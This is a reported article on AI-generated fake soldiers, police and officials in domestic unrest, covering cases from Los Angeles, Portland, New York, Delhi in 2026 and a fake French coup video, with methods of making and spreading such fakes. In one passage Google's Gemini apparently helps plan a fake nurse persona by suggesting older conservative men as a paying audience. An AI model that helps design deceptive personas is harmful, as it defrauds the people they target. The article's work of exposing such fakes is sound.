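# AI-generated soldiers, police and officials in domestic unrest

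## What counts as a synthetic soldier or official

In July 2026, students in New Delhi protested over the leak of a medical entrance exam. During the protests, a video spread online in which General N.S. Raja Subramani, India's Chief of Defence Staff, appeared to say that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned in anger because their children had been beaten at the protest site. He had not said this, and PIB Fact Check, the Indian government's fact-checking unit, called the video fake and AI-generated.

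Prokerala's *Govt debunks Pak accounts spreading fake AI-generated video of CDS Gen Subramani* (2026) describes one example of AI-generated media in which a soldier, police officer, minister or civil servant says or does something that nobody in office said or did. Such videos appear during protests, riots and domestic troop deployments. A *synthetic persona* is a person in AI-generated media whom somebody presents as real. An *invented official* is a synthetic persona in the role of soldier, police officer or civil servant who matches no real individual, like "Bob", the National Guardsman in a set of American videos. A *likeness deepfake* makes a real, named person appear to say or do something, as in the video of General Subramani. A persona's *operator* is whoever makes or runs it.

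The word "deepfake" can cover both a fake video of a real general and a video of an invented soldier, but most of the scholarship concerns the first kind. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, used a language model to sort 826 peer-reviewed papers and found a definition, stated or implied, in 659 of them. Of those definitions, 95.3% covered laying one person's identity over another's, and only 5.9% covered making up a person from nothing (a paper could count under both).

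### Techniques

Generative video is the usual way to make an invented official. A model generates a clip from a written description, sometimes with a still picture to start from, and nowadays often adds speech and background noise. The model has learned how scenes look and move from a huge amount of footage, so it can produce a clip of a tired soldier talking to his phone in the back of a truck when neither the soldier nor the truck exists.

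A likeness deepfake can start from real footage instead. Face-swapping software encodes one person's face as numbers and uses them to redraw the face in someone else's video, keeping the original pose and expression. Liu and colleagues note that it works poorly when the head turns far or something passes in front of the face. Lip-sync software redraws only the mouth, to fit a new soundtrack. Voice cloning can supply that soundtrack by using recordings of a person to read out any text in the same voice. Ministers and generals are easy to imitate because hours of video and audio of them are public. In November 2026, a video circulated that appeared to show India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, lamenting low morale in the army. *Video of Rajnath Singh Talking About 'Low Morale' in Indian Army* (Anika K, 2026) traced it to a real recording of him giving Diwali greetings to troops in Sikkim.

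Some synthetic officials are little more than a voice. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), a study of published fact checks, describes videos in which an imitation of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, speaks over slides or muted footage. The fact-checkers were mainly unsure whether the voice was produced by a machine or a human impressionist.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download and run on their own computer. A company that runs a generator as a service can refuse requests, but the maker of an open-weight model cannot do so once someone has downloaded it.

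### Four forms

The simplest form is a single clip of an invented official. In June 2025 a video showed a woman, supposedly a military attaché, saying that plotters had offered her €500,000 to assassinate Ibrahim Traoré, Burkina Faso's military ruler. DUBAWA, a West African fact-checking organisation, ran it through detection tools, one of which gave a 98% probability that it was a deepfake. It is hard to say who the victim is. Because the woman is invented, nobody has lost control of their own face or name, but the army whose uniform she wears, the viewers and anyone the story accuses all have a grievance.

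Only the army can deny a clip of an unnamed soldier with any authority, and it has to prove a negative without a name to check against its records. The Indian protests of July 2026 show the difference between unnamed and named figures. On 24 July, intelligence agencies said they *suspected* that various clips of uniformed personnel making political remarks were misleading or fabricated, according to Prokerala's *Intelligence agencies warn of deepfake campaign targeting Army amid CJP protests*. On 25 July, PIB Fact Check could state flatly that the named general had not made the statement attributed to him. An army can also warn the public in general terms, as Bangladesh's did on 1 December 2026 (*Bangladesh Army warns of AI-generated disinformation spreading across social media*, 2026), but a general warning does not tell people which clips to disbelieve.

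A clip of a sobbing 23-year-old conscript who begs not to die at the front is a borderline case. The Ukrainian army has no such man, so he seems to be an invented official, but Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Real Ukrainian Soldier Crying And Begging For Help* (2026) concludes that the operator most likely used the face of a Russia-based streamer. If so, the streamer has grounds for complaint even though the clip never names him.

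An invented soldier can also have a lasting social media account. "Jessica Foster", a blonde US Army soldier on Instagram, first posted a video at Thanksgiving 2025 and gained more than a million followers in about four months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She’s made with AI* (2026). More than 50 photos and videos showed her beside Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky and Lionel Messi, so the account also contained false images of real people. Those people have grounds for complaint, as do the followers who pay for what they think is a woman's attention. An army can check a name and rank against its records, and an Army spokeswoman said officials could find no record of Foster. This had little visible effect on the account. After reporters asked for comment, the operator posted a new picture of Foster aboard a military vessel in the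 Strait of Hormuz.

A likeness deepfake of a named commander or minister, such as General Subramani or Rajnath Singh, has an obvious victim who can deny saying the words. If the operator altered real footage, a fact-checker can also show the original next to the forgery. But a protester who already distrusts the government may not believe a denial from PIB Fact Check, which belongs to the same government that the general appears to criticise in the deepfake.

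The last form is the fake news report that announces an act by the army or the government. A December 2025 video used invented reporters to announce that an unidentified colonel had taken power in France. It drew more than 12 million views, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). Because the colonel was unnamed and did not speak, no officer could complain of impersonation, but the video wronged the French state and the viewers it frightened. British examples are less serious. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* lists false announcements of airport toilet fees, a tax on Christmas decorations and National Health Service charges for over-60s. Many of these clips use the imitation Starmer voice, and so combine impersonation with a fake news report. A false report of a public event is easier to refute in one respect, because people outside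 the government can also disprove it. Any journalist in Paris, for example, could see that there had been no coup.

That advantage is smaller where few people can check in person. Russian military units have used AI-generated videos to fake the capture of Ukrainian towns they did not control, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). The army that supposedly captured the towns is also behind the videos, so it is very unlikely to correct them.

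### Uniform, rank, accent

A viewer who sees a stranger in uniform on a phone screen can judge them only by outward cues. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a study of risks to African politics, draws on a framework by Haidemariam and Zheng that treats a synthetic identity as a bundle of such cues. These include names, profile pictures, clothing, accent, biographical details, regional references, religious symbols, ways of interacting and political memories. An operator can choose cues that together mark the persona as a member of a particular community. The cues may affect how viewers classify the persona, how similar to themselves they find it, and whether they feel threat or sympathy.

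Schroeder and colleagues suggest this about influence campaigns but have not tested it on viewers. They are thinking mainly of personas that sound like "someone like me" in ethnicity, religion or politics. A synthetic soldier seems to need two sorts of cue at once. Uniform, rank and setting suggest that he is in a position to know, while accent, slang and a weary manner suggest that he is an ordinary person from a particular place. A general's credibility comes mostly from his rank. In the French coup video, it came from the setting, which included the Eiffel Tower, the blue lights of a police car, and people who talked like reporters.

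Identity cues are now easy to fake. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) separates synthetic content (a false event) from synthetic identity (a false person). It points out that a matching voice or a consistent persona used to take real effort to fake, so people could treat it as rough proof.

But individual cues can still be wrong. Foster's insignia variously identified her as a staff sergeant, a Ranger school graduate or a one-star general, and one uniform showed her first name where the surname belongs. Hundreds of AI-generated videos of Iranian women soldiers and pilots circulated in early 2026, although Iran bars women from combat. A civilian scrolling past has no reason to notice mistakes that a veteran spots in seconds. Some commenters called Foster a fake, but many others sent heart-eyes emojis.

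Schroeder and colleagues recommend that detection systems check where the cues came from and whether they agree with one another, instead of looking only at repeated text or posting frequency. They add that models perform worse in many African languages than in English, so a persona that uses one of these languages is more likely to make mistakes, but the automated moderation meant to catch it also performs worse.

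### Operators

The profit-seeker posts whatever draws views, a practice known as *engagement farming*. The maker of the French coup video was a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who had learned to generate videos from a YouTube course and found that fake news brought the most traffic. He told the news agency AFP that the video earned him seven euros. He later made more by selling coaching at about ten euros an hour. Foster's operator posted free patriotic pictures on Instagram and linked to a paid account. That account was first on OnlyFans, which removed it because its creators must be verified humans, and then on Fanvue, which allows AI models.

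Satirists use the same tools and expect the audience to get the joke. In 2022 people pasted Zelensky and Vladimir Putin into film scenes, and Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, judge that most of these were obvious parodies. But people who see a clip later may not realise that it was a joke or that its maker disclosed it was fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that members of the public in Sudan made deepfakes for sarcasm or to raise awareness. It also reports that footage openly declared to be AI-generated later circulated as authentic and was shared by national television.

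Partisans want a cause to win, and they can be hard to distinguish from the state. In Burkina Faso, a group of online activists called the "Rapid-Intervention Communication Battalion" spreads the military government's propaganda. States also make synthetic media themselves. Arab News attributes false clips of Beyoncé and Pope Leo XIV praising Traoré to the Burkinabe junta. Some state use is not deceptive. In April 2022, Ukraine's government released a deepfake of Putin walking through the ruins of Mariupol and confessing to war crimes, under a title that made clear the scene was imagined.

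These motives can overlap. The Burkinabe teenager mostly wanted money, but he also said he had made the video to scare people, and that French media told lies about his part of Africa. Foster's politics may be only for show. Often nobody knows the motive. PIB Fact Check blamed "Pakistani propaganda accounts" for spreading the Subramani video but did not say who made it.

An *influence operation* is an organised effort to sway a public while hiding who is behind it. It need not involve AI, and a lone teenager chasing advertising money does not count as one. Schroeder and colleagues rank the AI-assisted kinds by how much the software does on its own. At the lowest level, people use a model to write, translate or vary their messages. At the next, people direct a set of synthetic personas, each with its own identity. Above that, software agents adjust the campaign to the reactions they get, and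 at the highest level, which is still speculative, they also revise its intermediate goals. Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous systems yet run operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models first. In conflict-affected African states, they see domestic governments and their challengers as the most immediate risk, ahead of foreign powers. A commercial account could also change its purpose. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, thinks the biggest risk is that anonymous accounts like Foster's become a "bot army" for propaganda, according to a Washington Post report on Foster carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

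### Gabon, 2019, and Ukraine, 2022

Two episodes from before the present generation of video tools still shape the discussion, and both concern presidents.

Ali Bongo, the president of Gabon, had a stroke in October 2018 and disappeared from public view. At the end of December his government released a video of his New Year address to show that he was well, but many viewers concluded that he was not. His face looked stiff, his speech sounded unlike him, and critics counted about 13 blinks in two minutes, less than half the usual rate, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019). Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had twice run against Bongo, called it a deepfake. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, thought something looked wrong but would not say for certain whether it was fake. Deeptrace Labs, a detection company, believed the video was not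 a deepfake but would not say so with certainty.

On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state broadcaster and announced a "national restoration council". Loyal forces put down the coup within hours, killing two of the soldiers and arresting their leader. Bongo stayed in power until another coup in August 2023. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reports that later forensic analysis found no sign of manipulation in the video. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes the president's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

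The Gabon case shows that a real recording of a head of state can fail to convince people that it is real. The soldiers' statement gives weaker support to the common claim, made in roughly that form by MIT Technology Review, that the mere idea of deepfakes helped to set off the coup attempt. They said that the speech had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to rule, according to DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019), and a video of a sick man would reinforce the same doubts even if everyone believed it was genuine.

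The Ukrainian case involved an actual forgery. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers placed a video of about a minute on the website of the television station Ukraine 24 and ran a matching message across its live news ticker. In the video, President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The lips matched passably, but viewers noticed that the accent was off and the head looked wrong, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). Ukrainian officials had been warning of such a fake for weeks. Zelensky responded with a video on Telegram. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took the forgery down, but it got a boost on the Russian network VKontakte. Press reports blamed Russia, but Twomey and colleagues found no significant evidence of who was responsible.

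John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the Zelensky deepfake failed because it was unconvincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. He warned against assuming that later deepfakes would be as badly made. A quick reply is possible only when the person shown is real and available. Bongo, who was convalescing in Morocco, could not dispel the doubts in person, and an invented soldier has no real counterpart who could reply.

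## Documented cases from the United States, India and France

### "Bob" of the National Guard, June 2025

In June 2025 President Donald Trump's immigration raids set off protests in Los Angeles, and Trump sent in the National Guard, a reserve force that usually answers to state governors. An AI-generated soldier called Bob soon appeared on TikTok, speaking as if he were on the deployment. In one clip he offered a behind-the-scenes look at his unit preparing its equipment for "today's gassing". A little later he complained that people were throwing balloons full of oil at him. Dodds quoted both remarks in *Fake videos and AI chatbots drive disinformation about LA protests*, an article in The Independent.

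Neither Dodds nor the Guard named the maker of the Bob video, so any account of its purpose is a guess. Bob chats happily about gassing a crowd, which makes the Guard look callous, but he also comes under attack, which makes the protesters look dangerous. Dodds found that most of the AI videos The Independent saw that week catered to conservatives, though at least one TikTok account, with more than 300,000 views, catered to people who wanted messages of solidarity with immigrants. Dodds described the Bob video as viral, but neither he nor the Guard said how many people watched it.

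The broadcaster France 24 debunked the video, and on 11 June the National Guard responded with *Guard Identifies AI-Generated Fake Videos* (2025), a notice of a few sentences that almost entirely lists mistakes anyone could look for. The name tape on the uniform read "Bob" instead of a surname. The rank read "E-6", which is a pay grade; a soldier of that grade wears a staff sergeant's chevrons. Gibberish appeared where the words "U.S. Army" belong, and in one video Bob ate a burrito through his mask. The Guard did not mention searching its personnel records or investigating who had made the videos.

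People also misidentified real pictures that week, with help from chatbots. Photographs showed Guard members crammed together asleep on a floor in Los Angeles. ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot built into X, identified the pictures for users as probably from Afghanistan in 2021, according to CBS News findings that Dodds cites.

### Soldiers against Trump, July and October 2025

The next AI-generated soldier was not linked to any deployment. On 23 July 2025 an Instagram account called 8secondthings posted "Troops Against Trump", in which a man in uniform says that he swore an oath to the Constitution and watched friends die for democracy, then berates his audience for worshipping a con man who thinks he is a king. In *The 'Troops Against Trump ... What Happened To Us?' Video Is NOT Real*, Miller easily established the clip's origin because the account's information page describes an artist who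 makes AI satire. The same clip ran on TikTok.

Miller also noted that the soldier's name tape in the picture looked more like a licence plate than a name, with one vowel among seven consonants and a second character from outside the English alphabet. He added that real videos of this kind are rare because Defense Department rules, and in some cases federal law, forbid soldiers in uniform to make partisan political statements. That rarity is a reason for suspicion, but it may also be part of the appeal, since someone who wants to hear a serving soldier denounce the president will hardly ever find a real one doing so on camera.

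It is unknown how many people believed this soldier was real. The satire notice was on the account's information page, so a viewer who saw the clip in a feed would have had to look for it.

At the end of September 2025, Trump ordered troops to Portland, Oregon, which he described as ravaged by war. On 1 October, the X account @JerryWillResist shared an AI-generated video in which a general tells his soldiers that he has seen real war zones and that Portland is not one. He says that they are there to protect Trump, and that Trump wants to distract the public from the Epstein files, the records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Duke (2025), in *Video Of Army General Telling Troops They Are In Portland*, identified the account that shared the video but did not establish who made it. Hashtags on the post, such as #TrumpIsUnfitForOffice, are evidence of the sharer's aim, but the maker's may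 have been different.

Duke ran the video through Hive Moderation, a commercial detection tool, which scored it as 99.7% AI-generated. The errors in the uniform would have been enough to show that the video was fake. The general had two stars on his hat, the insignia of a major general, but three on his chest, the insignia of a lieutenant general. Later in the clip, the stars on the hat turned into an unreadable shape. The strip that should read "U.S. Army" read "B.I. Arm.", and none of his three medals was a recognisable Army medal, though one resembled the Combat Infantryman Badge.

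A general is an odd choice for an invented official because the US Army has few generals and publishes their names, so in principle anyone could compare his face with the real ones. The high rank gave the character more authority but made him easier to expose than an invented private.

### New York police arresting immigration agents, December 2025

By December 2025, the AI-generated clips had moved from showing officials criticising Trump to showing police arresting his agents. In a clip posted on 4 December, a New York police officer confronts an agent of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency behind the raids. The officer says that he has authority on this block and that the agent cannot snatch people off the street without a warrant. A copy dated 6 December, captioned "New York showing how it's done", adds ten seconds of officers standing on a subway platform with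 two handcuffed ICE agents.

This time there is good evidence of the source. Duke (2025), in *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real*, traced the first scene to the Instagram account @mikewaynedotcom and found many similar clips on a TikTok account of the same name. The creator, who goes by Mike Wayne, also had at least two accounts on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and several of the TikTok clips still had the Sora logo. Duke did not report a motive. He found that other people had copied the clips to other platforms, and noted that such copies often lose both the logo and any disclosure by the original creator. Viewers therefore had a fair chance of learning from Wayne's own page that the arrests never happened, but much less chance if they saw a copy.

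The name on the officer's chest strip, "A. Hernandez", is plausible, but Duke found garbled lettering on the shoulder patch. In the clip of Bob six months earlier, the name, rank and service were all wrong. Someone who had memorised the Guard's checklist in June could easily have taken Officer Hernandez for a real officer, though two clips are too few to establish a trend.

Clips on the same theme were still spreading in several languages in January 2026, when federal immigration agents shot dead two American citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026) lists mistakes in the clips: a subway sign for "Sotrée Seet", uniforms marked "pice" and "IICE", and agents who barely react while police officers seize them. The Las Vegas police said they had seen a rise in AI-generated images and video connected with their officers, and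 that they take no part in proactive immigration enforcement.

Genuine bystander footage was important that month because it contradicted the official account of both shootings. Brittani Kollar of MediaWise, a media literacy project, told DW that viral fakes can push real videos out of people's feeds. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute warned that disinformation campaigns may release fakes for that purpose, though DW reported no evidence that anyone had done so in Minneapolis. Radsch also pointed to a more ordinary motive, since ICE raids are a lucrative subject for people who want followers and advertising money.

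### "Jessica Foster", November 2025 to March 2026

Foster's pictures followed the news rather than any single protest or deployment. They showed her walking on a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the strikes on Iran, holding the captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and giving a speech to a "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. The political content came from the people she was pictured with, since her captions contained hardly any argument. One was "Best job in the world", and her first post was a request for comments from straight men who like American army girls.

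Nobody has publicly identified the account's operator, who did not answer questions from The Washington Post. The account's reach is better documented than in the other American cases. It had more than a million followers and drew over 100,000 comments, according to the Post's report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The verified account of a Brazilian transport official liked most of her photographs and called her beautiful. One follower asked why she never replied. Her paid Fanvue profile gave her location as Fort Bragg, a large Army base in North Carolina, and asked subscribers for patience "since i am not a robot". The profile collected more than 10,000 likes within days, but Fanvue would not share information about the account, so its earnings are unknown.

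Sam Gregory, who runs the video-advocacy group Witness, thought Foster was obviously AI-generated. He pointed to visible glitches, pictures with no traceable origin and the lack of any history for a woman who supposedly spent her time with world leaders. The missing history is useful evidence however realistic the pictures are, because a soldier who met Trump, Zelensky and Putin within a few months would have appeared in other people's photographs too.

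Meta, which owns Instagram, did not respond to the Post. Foster's account came down in March 2026. The Post also found similar accounts of AI-generated women posing as soldiers, truckers and police officers who support Trump. *AI MAGA Influencer, Service Member Scams Fuel 'Digital Stolen Valor' Rise* describes a related persona, "Emily Hart", a conservative nurse created by a 22-year-old medical student who told the magazine Wired that he wanted extra income. He had used Google's Gemini to refine the idea, and the chatbot had suggested that older conservative American men were a loyal audience with money to spend. Foster's paid account suggests a similar plan but does not prove one. When Military.com asked the Pentagon about such personas, an official referred the question to the FBI, which had not replied when the article appeared.

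### Delhi, July 2026

Most of the American cases involve a single clip or a single account. In Delhi, several kinds of fake appeared within a week, alongside many ordinary rumours, while thousands of angry people were on the streets.

The leaked exam was NEET-UG, the national entrance test for India's medical colleges. A movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) gathered students at Jantar Mantar, a protest site near Parliament, and demanded that the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan, resign. On 20 July the protesters marched on Parliament, and the march turned violent. Police and protesters blamed each other, according to Deccan Chronicle's *15 Fake Social Media Posts Rebutted By Delhi Police Since CJP Protest* (2026).

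The first false stories about soldiers appeared the same day and required no AI. Posts claimed that the army had deployed around Parliament, that soldiers had fired on protesters, killing some, and that Prime Minister Narendra Modi had fled the building. According to Patrika's *CJP Protest* (2026), the Indian Army replied that it had no troops on the streets and that the police and paramilitary forces were handling the protest. The Army called this a familiar trick, in which people attach invented claims about soldiers to footage of civilian protests.

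By 22 July, Delhi Police had rebutted at least 15 posts. Some alleged that officers had assaulted a 12-year-old girl, that a girl had died in a stampede after a baton charge, and that officers had used pellet guns and batons fitted with nails. Because the police were judging accusations against their own officers, these rebuttals show what the police deny but do not establish what happened.

On 24 July the Delhi Police responded to a video in which a man said he was one of their sub-inspectors and had just resigned to join the students. Prokerala's *Delhi Police trashes social media video of 'sub-inspector'* (2026) reports that the police searched their records and found no sub-inspector who matched the details he gave. This is decent evidence that he was not who he said he was, but it doesn't show whether he was a real person or AI-generated. The police called the video false and misleading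 but did not say that it was AI-generated, and a real person can put on a uniform and lie. The sub-inspector may therefore not be a synthetic persona, even though operators give invented officials this kind of story.

#### The twenty soldiers

India's intelligence agencies issued a broader alert on the same day. The news agency IANS reported in *Intelligence Agencies Warn of Deepfake Campaign Targeting Army* (2026) that since the protests began, officials had counted nearly 20 video posts in which army personnel criticised the government over the exam leak. An official said that certain actors aimed to flood social media with AI-generated videos made to look like messages from police or soldiers. The agencies expected the army to be the main target because Indians trust it so much.

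Investigators could not identify the people in the videos, whose uniforms had no name tags, insignia or other identifying features. An account would upload a video, people would share it widely for a few hours, and then it would disappear. One official thought this was a deliberate way to make the source harder to trace. Officials gave no view counts for any of the videos.

The missing name tag and the early deletion fit a disinformation campaign. Leaving out the name tag avoids the kind of lettering that gave away Bob and the Portland general, and leaves the army no name to look up. Deleting the video early removes the original file while copies keep circulating. But both features would also fit a real soldier who disagreed with the government and, fearing punishment, covered his name, posted the video, and took it down when it spread further than he had expected.

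The agencies voiced only a suspicion and were still investigating, but the summary box on the same news page described the clips as more than 20 "fabricated" videos. Officials counted about 20 suspicious videos in Delhi that week. There may well have been a wave of invented soldiers, but no public analysis has separated the generated videos from any that were staged or genuine.

#### The minister and the general

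The evidence is stronger for the two clips of named people. On 24 July, PIB Fact Check said that someone had used AI to alter a video of Pradhan, the minister whose resignation the students wanted. Hindustan Times' *Govt fact-checks Pradhan's altered clip* (2026) reports that the unit blamed Pakistani propaganda accounts for circulating it.

The video of General Subramani, India's most senior officer, followed a day later. It shows him falsely announcing the resignation of 30,000 soldiers. According to Prokerala's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026), he also calls the situation a catastrophe, asks the government to be lenient towards the students, and asks Modi to step in and make the education minister resign, which was the protesters' main demand. He warns that the armed forces will otherwise be divided.

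PIB Fact Check published the original recording that the operator had used, in which Subramani invites the public to the Durand Cup, a football tournament, and lists the five host cities. This is the best evidence in the Indian episode because anyone can compare the two clips without having to trust the government. The original also helps to date the forgery. Subramani mentions that the president unveiled the trophy "earlier this month", and the tournament opened on 25 July, the day of the debunking, so the footage was at most a few weeks old when the operator used it.

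The maker of the video is unknown, and so is the size of its audience.

### The evidence against Pakistan

Indian officials blamed Pakistan from the first day, and the Army did so on 20 July. On 23 July, Delhi Police said they had identified more than 480 Pakistan-based accounts spreading misinformation about the protest, and that the same accounts had been active during Operation Sindoor, India's military operation against Pakistan in May 2025. Senjo M R (2026), in *Delhi police flag over 480 Pak handles spreading fake posts*, attributes the claim to a police official's social media post. The next day, another police video gave the figure as more than 400. On 25 July, Deputy Commissioner Rohit Rajbir Singh told a press conference that the police had identified and blocked more than 400 accounts, according to The Pioneer's *Social media amplifying false claims on CJP protest* (2026). Webindia123's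 *Over 400 Pak-operated social media handles identified spreading fake content* (2026) adds that Singh accused the accounts of spreading deepfakes, other AI-generated content and edited photographs.

The two numbers may be compatible, since the police could have found 480 accounts and blocked 400 of them by the end of the week. But outsiders can't check either number. Officials said how many accounts there were and what the accounts had done in 2025, but the public statements contained no login records or technical findings to show how the police had concluded that the accounts were in Pakistan.

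The intelligence agencies were more careful than the police. In the alert of 24 July, they did not rule out a role for foreign actors, and they noted that accounts backed by Pakistan's Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI) had spread fake videos of Indian losses during Operation Sindoor. That is a reason to look at Pakistan first, but it does not connect the ISI to any particular video in July 2026.

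Two weeks later, on 5 August, Punjabi Jagran's *CJP ਅੰਦੋਲਨ ’ਚ ਵੱਡੀ ਡਿਜੀਟਲ ਸਾਜ਼ਿਸ਼ ਦਾ ਪਰਦਾਫਾਸ਼* (2026) reported that the police had asked Meta, Google and X for the IP addresses, server logs, login histories and owners' names of thousands of fake accounts that had appeared during the protests. Forensic teams had not yet determined whether the accounts ran from India or abroad, whether one server controlled them, or whether any organisation had paid for the campaign. These accounts may be a different group from the 480, which the police were investigating separately. Even so, it is strange that a foreign conspiracy was announced in July when the police were still trying to find out in August which country the accounts were in.

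The investigators were also looking at people in India. Police sources told Punjabi Jagran that they might send notices to the CJP's founder, Abhijit Dipke, and other activists, and question them. The sources blamed four days of stone-throwing at police and journalists on a planned digital campaign between 20 and 23 July. They gave no way to estimate how much stone-throwing would have happened without the campaign.

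In October 2026 the police made a narrower claim. After further protests in Delhi, their cyber unit investigated accounts that had spread rumours and inflammatory posts, and traced at least one to Pakistan, according to Webindia123's *Handle registered in Pakistan* (2026). A claim about one account is easier to believe than a claim about 480, but where an account was registered is evidence about that account only, and does not show who made the videos it shares.

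PIB Fact Check accused Pakistani accounts of circulating the Subramani video, which is a different claim from saying they made it. The accusation is quite plausible, since India and Pakistan had fought only a year earlier and a Pakistani nationalist would not need orders to share a clip in which India's top general predicts a split in the army. An Indian student, a satirist or someone chasing views could still have made it. The Indian government also had an interest in a foreign explanation, because it was facing a large protest movement with a domestic grievance. The evidence made public so far supports some Pakistani amplification, mostly on the word of Indian officials, but does not establish that the Pakistani state or anyone else in Pakistan produced the video.

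### After the resignation

By 26 July Pradhan had resigned and the CJP had ended its protest, according to headlines in The Pioneer. The resignation came within about a day of the video in which the fake general called for it, but the students had been demanding it for much longer, and nothing suggests that the video contributed.

Indian officials say the fakes then shifted to Prime Minister Modi. Unnamed intelligence officials cited in Nanjappa (2026), *Pakistani deepfake campaign shifts focus to PM Modi to reignite student protests*, counted scores of videos about him. Several deepfakes showed him announcing strict action against the students who had protested at Jantar Mantar. Some of the accounts used a real speech in which he promised action against the "paper mafia", the gangs that sell exam papers, and thanked students for their suggestions. In a later speech, he asked people to forgive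 those who had shouted abusive slogans at him.

The altered videos contradicted what the authorities were doing. Delhi's government had said that it was taking no adverse legal action against the students, and it ordered the closure of 13 police cases arising from the protests. That makes the Modi fakes easier to refute than the soldiers in unmarked uniforms, because a student who feared arrest could look up the decision. The rest of the officials' account is harder to assess, because it concerns identity and intention and the officials spoke anonymously. They said that the same Pakistani accounts had switched from the army to Modi, and that the aim was to bring students back onto the streets and change the regime.

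Fakes of this type continued to appear after the students had gone home. Anika K traced the November 2026 deepfake of the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, to a Diwali greeting. As in the Subramani deepfake, the operator took a harmless ceremonial message and replaced the words with an admission that the army was in trouble.

### The colonel's coup in France, December 2025

The teenager who made the fake video about France invented the crisis as well as the people, with no real protest or deployment there to exploit. A colonel's seizure of power probably seemed less far-fetched in Burkina Faso, where the teenager lived and where army officers took power twice in 2022.

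We know more about this operator than about almost any other because he talked to AFP. We have only his word for his motives, but no one has produced evidence of a sponsor, and a state or party that wanted to unsettle France would presumably have paid him more than he earned.

Published view counts for the video differ, but not necessarily because anybody made a mistake. A post's view count keeps rising while the post stays up, so a reporter who looks a day later will find a higher number, and a total that includes reposts will be higher still. Arab News reported "more than 12 million" views, which is best read as a lower bound on plays. None of the published figures show how many people believed that France had a new ruler, because they count plays rather than people, and some viewers may have watched the video several times or shared it as a joke.

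At that figure, the seven euros he earned come to about 58 cents per million views. The views brought him almost no advertising income, and were worth more for the reputation they gave him, which could help sell his coaching.

President Emmanuel Macron told readers of the newspaper La Provence that a worried African head of state had written to him to ask what was going on. His government asked Meta to remove the video from Facebook, but Meta at first declined because it found no breach of its rules.

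### How common these fakes are

Viral cases give a poor idea of how much misinformation is AI-generated. Dodds described AI-generated fakes in Los Angeles as one new addition to older kinds of misinformation. People were also sharing photographs from earlier protests, pictures with false captions and footage from video games, and Senator Ted Cruz was among those who shared recycled material. One widely shared photograph of a pallet of bricks, presented as proof that somebody was funding the rioters, was taken on a street in New Jersey.

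Delhi looks similar. By 22 July, police teams were examining hundreds of viral videos and posts, and the false claims they listed were mostly plain allegations about police violence. By 24 July, intelligence agencies had counted nearly 20 videos of soldiers. The agencies used different methods, so the two counts don't yield a percentage. But they suggest that videos suspected of showing invented officials were a small part of what people shared, even in the week when the authorities were most alarmed about them.

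*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* uses fact-checkers' archives to count cases more systematically. The fake officials it describes are civilians, as in the Starmer imitations. Any percentage calculated from such an archive reflects what fact-checkers chose to write about, and they tend to pick claims that have already spread widely and that they can confirm or refute. A false tax announcement meets both conditions, but a video that shows a soldier with no name tag and disappears after three hours may meet neither. A count of fact checks is therefore likely to miss many of the clips that worried the Indian agencies.

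## How the videos are made and spread

Reporters and fact-checkers have reconstructed most of the process from finished clips and the accounts that posted them, and a few operators have described it themselves. Someone picks a subject and writes a few lines. An AI generator turns them into a video of a talking figure, an account posts the clip, and other accounts copy it. Someone usually tries to earn money from the views.

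### Subject and script

People who make these videos generally take their subjects from the news. The Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, in *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), identified 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests linked to 18 countries. A person who ran at least three such accounts told its reporters that they would spot a trend in the news and then make videos of marches in the country concerned. The cause did not matter much. One account posted videos supporting each of the two candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election within hours of each other.

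AI-generated soldiers mostly talk about home. *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated* (Tuquero, 2026), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI-generated American service members during the war with Iran. Each account tended to use one kind of background and one script. In one video, a woman in the snow tells her parents not to worry, says she is standing her ground for the American people, and asks whether she has earned a follow. In another, posted on 12 April, a woman in uniform tells her father that it is almost Christmas, so the operator was probably reusing an old script.

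These clips often open with "Wait, don't scroll," according to *Facebook Is Letting Accounts Commit Stolen Valor Using AI Slop of Troops* (Wilkins, 2026). A soldier on the Facebook page "America's Honor" opens that way, asks viewers to remember that he was someone's son, and then tells them to press the follow button. The page began posting in July 2026 and had more than 113,000 followers by early October.

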